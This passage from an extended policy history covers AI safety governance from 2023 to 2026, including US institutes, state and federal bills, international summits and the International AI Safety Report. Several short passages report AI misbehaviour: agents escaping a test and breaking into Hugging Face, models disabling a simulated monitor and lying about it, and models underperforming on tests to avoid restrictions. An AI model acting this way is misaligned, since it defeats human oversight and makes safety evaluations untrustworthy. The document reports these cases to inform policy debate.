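Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended Sunak's summit. She spoke of AI-made biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives, and acknowledged that people call such threats existential. Then she described a patient who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was trying to keep both groups of critics on the government's side.

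The institute belonged to NIST, a scientific agency that sets measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Like its British counterpart, it could test a model only if the company agreed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, much less than the £100 million the British taskforce had started with. Christiano, who had led safety work at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. By December it and the British institute had jointly tested one model from each company, looking at biology, hacking and software development, among other subjects. Several members of Congress proposed bills to establish the institute in law, but none passed, so its future depended on the next president.

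### What Trump cancelled and what he kept

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous", and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris AI summit in February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

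In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also gave the center a lot of national security work. It was to lead voluntary tests of AI for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

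The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It says AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy" and proposes steering federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also covers two subjects that Biden's order had dealt with. It has CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it requires institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

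Part of the worry about loss of control also survived, under a different justification. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in war. It proposes research on how to understand and control such systems. An AI alignment researcher could apply for money to do this research without changing her topic, although she might have to describe it differently.

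AI ethics lost more than AI safety did. The plan calls for NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, and Britain had similarly removed bias from its own institute's remit.

The testing agreements also continued. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites new ones that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had agreements with more of the leading companies than its predecessor had under Biden.

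### California and New York

Campaigners did not expect a federal law soon, so they turned to the states, especially California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sued a company that broke these rules.

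The hardest dispute concerned models whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls the copies or how people alter them. Opponents, including Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer still controlled. A developer would still have had to consider before release whether others could turn the model into a weapon. Supporters saw this requirement as the purpose of the bill, because a dangerous model cannot be recalled after its release.

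OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. This was a reasonable objection to having fifty state laws, but Congress was not close to passing a law of its own. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also thought a law should depend on where people use a system, such as in a hospital or a power grid. The first objection is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than none. The second has the same weakness as Britain's policy of regulating AI at the point of use, which does nothing about accidents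 that happen before a model is released.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the AI safety literature, catastrophe usually means something far worse.

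New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law gives a state official the power to approve a model before release.

The federal government tried several times to override state AI laws. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws he considered too burdensome, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

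### The models the government stopped

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the administration reconsidered its approach. On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier AI and security. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and officials would measure its abilities in classified tests. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

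Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. This was the cut-off a peer recalled in the House of Lords.

At the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider release in July. Adam Conner describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that when companies have just seen what happened to a competitor, a programme is voluntary in name only.

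The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its conclusion. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that Congress never authorised the system and that the public can't see the rules. A president could approve a friend's model and hold back a rival's without explaining either decision. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this because it had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February.

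The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Reporting suggests that the review is strict. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that during the 30-day window, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access would matter for safety because companies often use a model internally for some time before outsiders can examine it.

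Some smaller companies that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and feared that customers would come to prefer products with the government's approval. In September a coalition asked the White House to release its AI framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress could not write good rules without knowing the ones already in use.

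### "The whole thing is a hoax"

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and Amodei called for slower progress four days later. On 14 September Trump replied with a series of posts on his social network. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he attributed efforts to limit the technology to a conspiracy. The same day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump telling the audience over speakerphone that "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax".

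Trump had opposed AI regulation for years, but he now treated the warnings as an attack on himself. Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He accused Democrats of stirring up the panic and asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own firms. According to Nolan and Forlini, the administration also feared that a slowdown would mean losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had driven up. Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name in the same week.

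Taken literally, Trump's claim is hard to reconcile with his government's conduct. Officials had restricted Mythos in June because of what it could do, and OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. The administration could consistently believe that hackers with AI are dangerous and that AI taking over is a fantasy, but an agent that breaks into computers without permission is relevant to both hacking and AI takeover.

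Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign the accord on voluntary standards. He called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It fills one page, according to Basu, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". It resembles the promises Biden obtained in July 2023, which also relied on outside testing and had no penalties. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

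On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. By the middle of the month it had started work and told the companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

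Within five weeks of the hoax posts, the administration was asking companies for reports of rogue behaviour. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs the force, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called effective altruism dystopian. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, attended the December meeting that set the accord's first deadlines, but Stan does not list him among its leaders. Under Biden, a scientific agency had the main responsibility for testing. Its successor still tests models, but intelligence and defence officials now have more say over what the companies must do.

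### Congress and the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress had become more willing to legislate even before September. A year earlier Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a bill that would have required companies to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, and fined those that did not at least $1 million a day. Congress did not pass it.

The most important AI bill of 2026 began as a compromise between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they circulated a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the states would give up their powers in exchange for too little protection against advanced AI.

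In July they turned to a bill devoted to catastrophic risk, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Much of it comes from earlier texts. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as in Biden's order, and its thresholds for a catastrophic risk are those of California's SB 53. The harm must come from a weapon the model helped to make, from serious crimes or cyberattacks it committed without human oversight, or from the model escaping control.

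The duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit by an auditor that owns no stake in the company. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an assessment by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

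Evaluators have a reason to be strict because they could lose this licence if they approved a model that then proved too dangerous, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Without that threat, developers might hire whichever evaluator was easiest to satisfy.

The bill has weaknesses too. Evaluators would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use this test to justify a substantial chance of disaster, and nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. The bill also lets officials raise the computing power threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to this bill.

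Senators from both parties were working on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, even though public alarm in September had made many members of Congress want to act. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

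### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it and called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had supported since June.

The draft used the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment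 did not depend on the results.

Safety advocates were furious, and one described feeling "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they objected that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove imminent risk to a court. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Gold (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety, was now on the defensive.

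The most damaging criticism came from Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, which is closer to the safety field than to its opponents. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous model. He thought the company's commercial interests had influenced the draft, and feared that passing a weak law would leave Congress unwilling to pass a strong one.

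Anthropic had a reasonable case for involving a court. Officials had withdrawn two of its models from the public in June without asking a judge, and the Center for American Progress, which had no stake in the company, also wanted judicial review of such decisions. Requiring proof of "imminent" harm is harder to defend. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, but nobody could have shown a judge beforehand that it was about to happen. If a model's behaviour becomes clear only once it can cause a disaster, as Karnofsky feared in 2016, a government that must wait for such proof may act too late.

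### The position in December 2026

By early December there were three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, even the bipartisan draft had offered the companies relief from state laws.

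Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though the two are still talking. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model is released. This would put into law roughly what the administration has been doing since June, except that independent organisations would carry out the tests.

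The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies' own staff could use them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI, which Lutnick renamed to free innovators from regulation, could limit how fast a company's models improve, and so enforce the slower pace that Amodei has asked for. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

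Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any of the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

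## Summits, declarations and the United Nations

American law has little effect on how a laboratory in Beijing trains its models, and most countries have no frontier AI company to regulate. Governments that worried about catastrophic AI risk therefore also negotiated with one another. Between 2023 and 2026 they held four summits on AI and created two international scientific assessments, one at the United Nations, but they signed no treaty on catastrophic AI risk.

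Unlike a ratified treaty, a declaration signed by a minister places no legal duties on a country, since no court will enforce it and nobody can punish a government that ignores it. Negotiators choose soft verbs such as "affirm" and "resolve", and add "as appropriate" where a promise might be burdensome.

A declaration can still be useful. An official in Ottawa or Nairobi who wants money to study loss of control can quote a sentence that her own minister has signed. A declaration can also assign work, such as writing a report, and commit governments to meeting again, when they will want something to announce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls AI summits a "hook" for such announcements and cites Biden's executive order, which came out just before the first summit.

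### From the extinction statement to the Security Council

On 12 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the alarm bells over AI were "deafening" and were loudest from the people who had designed it. He wanted the world to take their warnings of an existential threat seriously. He also favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

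The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July, with Britain in the chair, but passed no resolution. Guterres again mentioned "catastrophic and existential risks" and attributed the warning to AI's creators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement, spoke of a risk of human extinction.

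In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

Both leaders relied on the standing of the people who had issued the warning, as the organisers of the statement had hoped politicians would. Neither had examined the case for expecting a catastrophe. Governments find a panel that summarises research much easier to accept than foreign inspectors, and they later built something like von der Leyen's panel but nothing like the agency Guterres had in mind.

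### The four summits

| Summit | Who signed | Words on catastrophic harm | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Mandate for an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | "severe risks" | Safety commitments from 16 companies; plans for a network of safety institutes |
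| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; the United States and Britain refused | None | A platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain and China | None | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and skills |

### Bletchley Park and its critics

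Rishi Sunak hoped that Britain would lead the world on AI safety, and he held the first summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. He invited China despite objections from his own party, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to involve every leading AI power. China sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the summit's declaration.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, which covers both misuse and loss of control. This is the declaration's only use of the word "catastrophic". The signatories also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", so the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had all accepted a text containing "alignment", a technical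 term from the older AI safety communities. They did not mention extinction or say how likely a catastrophe was.

The signatories made modest promises. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop its own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances". They looked forward to meeting again in 2024. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies on testing new models. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a "landmark agreement". That was a fair description of it as a statement of shared concern, since the United States and China both signed it despite their poor relations.

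More than 100 organisations and individuals, led by the Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. They complained that he had shut out the workers and communities AI already affected and that distant risks had dominated the preparations.

The agenda supports part of this complaint. Three of the four discussions on risk were about misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control. Only the fourth dealt with harms to society such as bias and damage to elections. The declaration is broader, and describes fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias, among other familiar concerns, as "critically important". A meeting may also reasonably concentrate on one problem. The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that covered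 present harms, and there was no comparable international text on catastrophic risk. The complaint about the guest list is harder to answer, because the companies were well represented and their critics were not.

Vice President Harris made a subtler version of the objection in London on the first day of the summit. She described a patient who loses his health insurance, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that such harms also "feel existential" to the people who suffer them.

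Harris was changing the meaning of "existential". A court can free the father and compensate him, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake after an extinction. Her argument, though, was about priorities. The father's case has already happened, its cause is known, and a government could act on it without first settling a scientific dispute. This is a good reason to act on present harms, but not a reason to neglect other risks. Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole.

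### Seoul's thresholds

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used nearly the same phrase. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) includes a pledge to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but it uses "severe" in place of "catastrophic".

The ministers used a milder word, "severe", but were much more specific than the signatories at Bletchley. They said a model could pose severe risks if it was able to help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The same was true if it could evade human oversight, either by deceiving people or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying itself and adjusting to new conditions without permission. The evaluators at METR had brought that term into use the year before. Officials can test for a specific ability, such as whether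 a model can copy itself to another computer, but not for "catastrophic harm".

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would become severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. If governments had agreed on these thresholds, a company could have exceeded a limit that it had not set itself.

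Sixteen companies made their own commitments in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists the leading American laboratories, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", with concrete examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. A company that could not keep the risks below the thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

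This went further on paper than the White House promises of 2023, which were mainly about testing and security. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach, as long as it explained the change publicly. A company under pressure from a competitor could therefore move the threshold instead of stopping.

The promises affected what companies published. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. Lawmakers then began to require similar documents. Under California's SB 53, breaking a promise of this kind can now lead to a fine.

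### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the series from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair and a guest list from over 100 countries. In the closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), the signatories listed their priorities as access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They included "safe" among about eight qualities they wanted AI to have, and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and they proposed no thresholds.

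Business Standard singled out the United States and Britain as the two major countries that had refused to sign. They gave different reasons. Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same words campaigners had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

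Guterres's emphasis had also changed. In remarks in Paris the United Nations published, he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in which a few countries and companies race ahead and most developing nations are "left out in the cold".

New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later, the first in the series in a developing country. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk", "safety" or "harm". The signatories came closest to the subject of Bletchley when they agreed that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". They took note of a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of testing tools and several sets of guidance, all non-binding. The declaration sets no date for another meeting, though Switzerland has offered to host one in Geneva in 2027.

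The companies' new promises were also much less demanding than those made in Seoul. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports voluntary commitments, the first of which is to share data on how people use AI. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gave the $200 billion of expected investment as much prominence as the declaration.

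The United States signed this time, and had little reason not to, because signing required nothing of it. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Much of the change came about because more countries attended. Most of the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi have no company that could train a frontier model, so a threshold for such models would give their ministers nothing to enforce. But these countries could lose a great deal if their schools and hospitals have no access to AI. A pandemic started with an AI system's help would kill people there too, but their governments had more influence over access to AI than over that risk. The hosts' aims also contributed to the change, since Britain had wanted a summit on safety, while France and India wanted investment.

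### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the scientific report that the Bletchley signatories had asked for. He published an interim version for Seoul, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. An independent team of more than 30 people drafts the text from existing research, and outside specialists review the early chapters. A full draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments but make the final decision, and they may not recommend particular policies.

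Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do the summaries of the UN's climate reports. Bengio's team can publish a finding that a government dislikes, but no government has to accept it. The latest panel has members from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China nominated a member and the United States did not, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The British AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, so the project depends on the British government's support.

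The report's senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI. This makes it harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In its assessment, the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities for this but were improving at some of them. The report considers separately what a system can do, whether it would tend to do it, and where people have deployed it.

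Most of the evidence on abilities comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

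A system with these abilities would still have to use them against people's wishes. Someone could instruct it to, but Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as the more common concern. They describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have noticed while the coin stayed in place.

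The danger also depends on what people connect the system to. An agent that can rent servers, spend money or manage a power grid has many more ways to do harm than a customer service chatbot, and competing companies have reasons to grant such permissions early.

Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench useless rules but may be too late if they wait for proof. The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Their report covers research published before December 2025, when models had shown such behaviour only in rudimentary forms in experiments. The following summer, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test and broke into another company's computers, at Hugging Face. This still fell well short of loss of control as the report defines it.

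Researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from this evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could make them possible.

### The network of institutes

At Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to connect their safety institutes. They welcomed this plan in the AI Seoul Summit declaration (2024) and set it out in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members and without China. Its members have since run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results match, because small differences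 in method can change a score.

The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members do not all study the same dangers, so they may agree on how to run a test but not on which tests to run. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* notes that South Korea's institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the American center concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

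### China's part

China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), it did not rule out taking part again. The Seoul summit had the most specific text on dangerous models and centred on a group of American allies, and either could have deterred China. The Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments, which suggests that the authorities did not object to the substance, since Zhipu is unlikely to have signed against their wishes.

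China also made its own proposals. Two weeks before Bletchley it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which demands that AI always remain under human control. The initiative also opposes arrangements that exclude developing countries or restrict their access to technology, an objection aimed at American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Outside the summits, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrow and had no inspectors either, but it directly addressed one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

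Scientists have often gone further than their governments. Since 2023, Bengio and Russell have met Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the dialogues with fostering consensus on extreme risks. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, the ministers in Seoul described unapproved replication as a possible severe risk, but they did not forbid it, and China did not sign their statement.

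### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of all governments. The General Assembly established both by consensus in August 2025. But when it voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries supported the list and the United States and Paraguay opposed it.

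Bengio became co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its web page for the *Preliminary Report* gives the central warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's growing abilities. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio added that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users.

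That claim is weaker than it may seem, because science can guarantee very little about any new technology. The "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" that Bengio cited in the same statement strengthens it. Governments should not treat the panel and the International AI Safety Report as separate confirmations, since Bengio leads both.

The panel's seven subjects go far beyond catastrophic risk and include health, jobs, culture and child safety. Partly for this reason, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs enough independence for scientists to be credible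 and enough political sense for governments to listen.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News article carried by Global Issues, presented the question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. Governments mostly talked about other subjects, and *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, finds one recurring theme in their statements, universal access to AI. It counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the large bloc of developing countries allied with China did not. The statements contained very little about where governments could prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace and security.

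### Did governments drop the subject?

The technical work that began at Bletchley and Seoul continued, although the summit texts alone suggest that governments lost interest in catastrophic risk. Over 27 months, the wording signatories agreed to went from "catastrophic" to "severe" to neither. As the summits took on more topics, the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope and gave loss of control its own section. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, wrote in the report's foreword that "safety and security remain critical priorities". His government hosted a summit that same month, and the summit's declaration did not contain the word "safety".

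*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, also has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act is binding law, and the code of practice that companies can use to comply with it treats loss of control as a risk they must assess and reduce, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). This constrains companies more than anything ministers signed at a summit, although Meta refused to sign the code.

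Moving the subject to experts let testers in Seoul and London keep working together while their ministers disagreed, and a technical report was less likely to provoke Trump than a declaration. But experts who found that a model could copy itself had no power to ban the release of such models. The ministers in Seoul had planned to prepare decisions of that kind, but no later summit returned to the thresholds.

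Calls for a slower pace in September 2026 made the question political again. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, before Burnham can put his Manchester Compact to a G20 summit in Britain. The Dialogue's new co-chairs were planning its agenda in November 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to build it around the panel's findings.

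## How universities and researchers took up the subject

Until recently, universities had trained few experts on catastrophic AI risk for governments to rely on. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. By 2025 she was calling AI safety a "super, super hot topic".

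### Bengio's new research and the *Science* article

Young researchers find it hard to work on a subject that the people who hire them consider eccentric, so it mattered that some of the most senior researchers changed their minds. Bengio had spent his career making AI more capable. He had thought machines as intelligent as people were decades or even centuries away, but in July 2023 he told the Senate that they could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He then redirected his research, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about $30 million from donors, to develop a design he calls Scientist AI.

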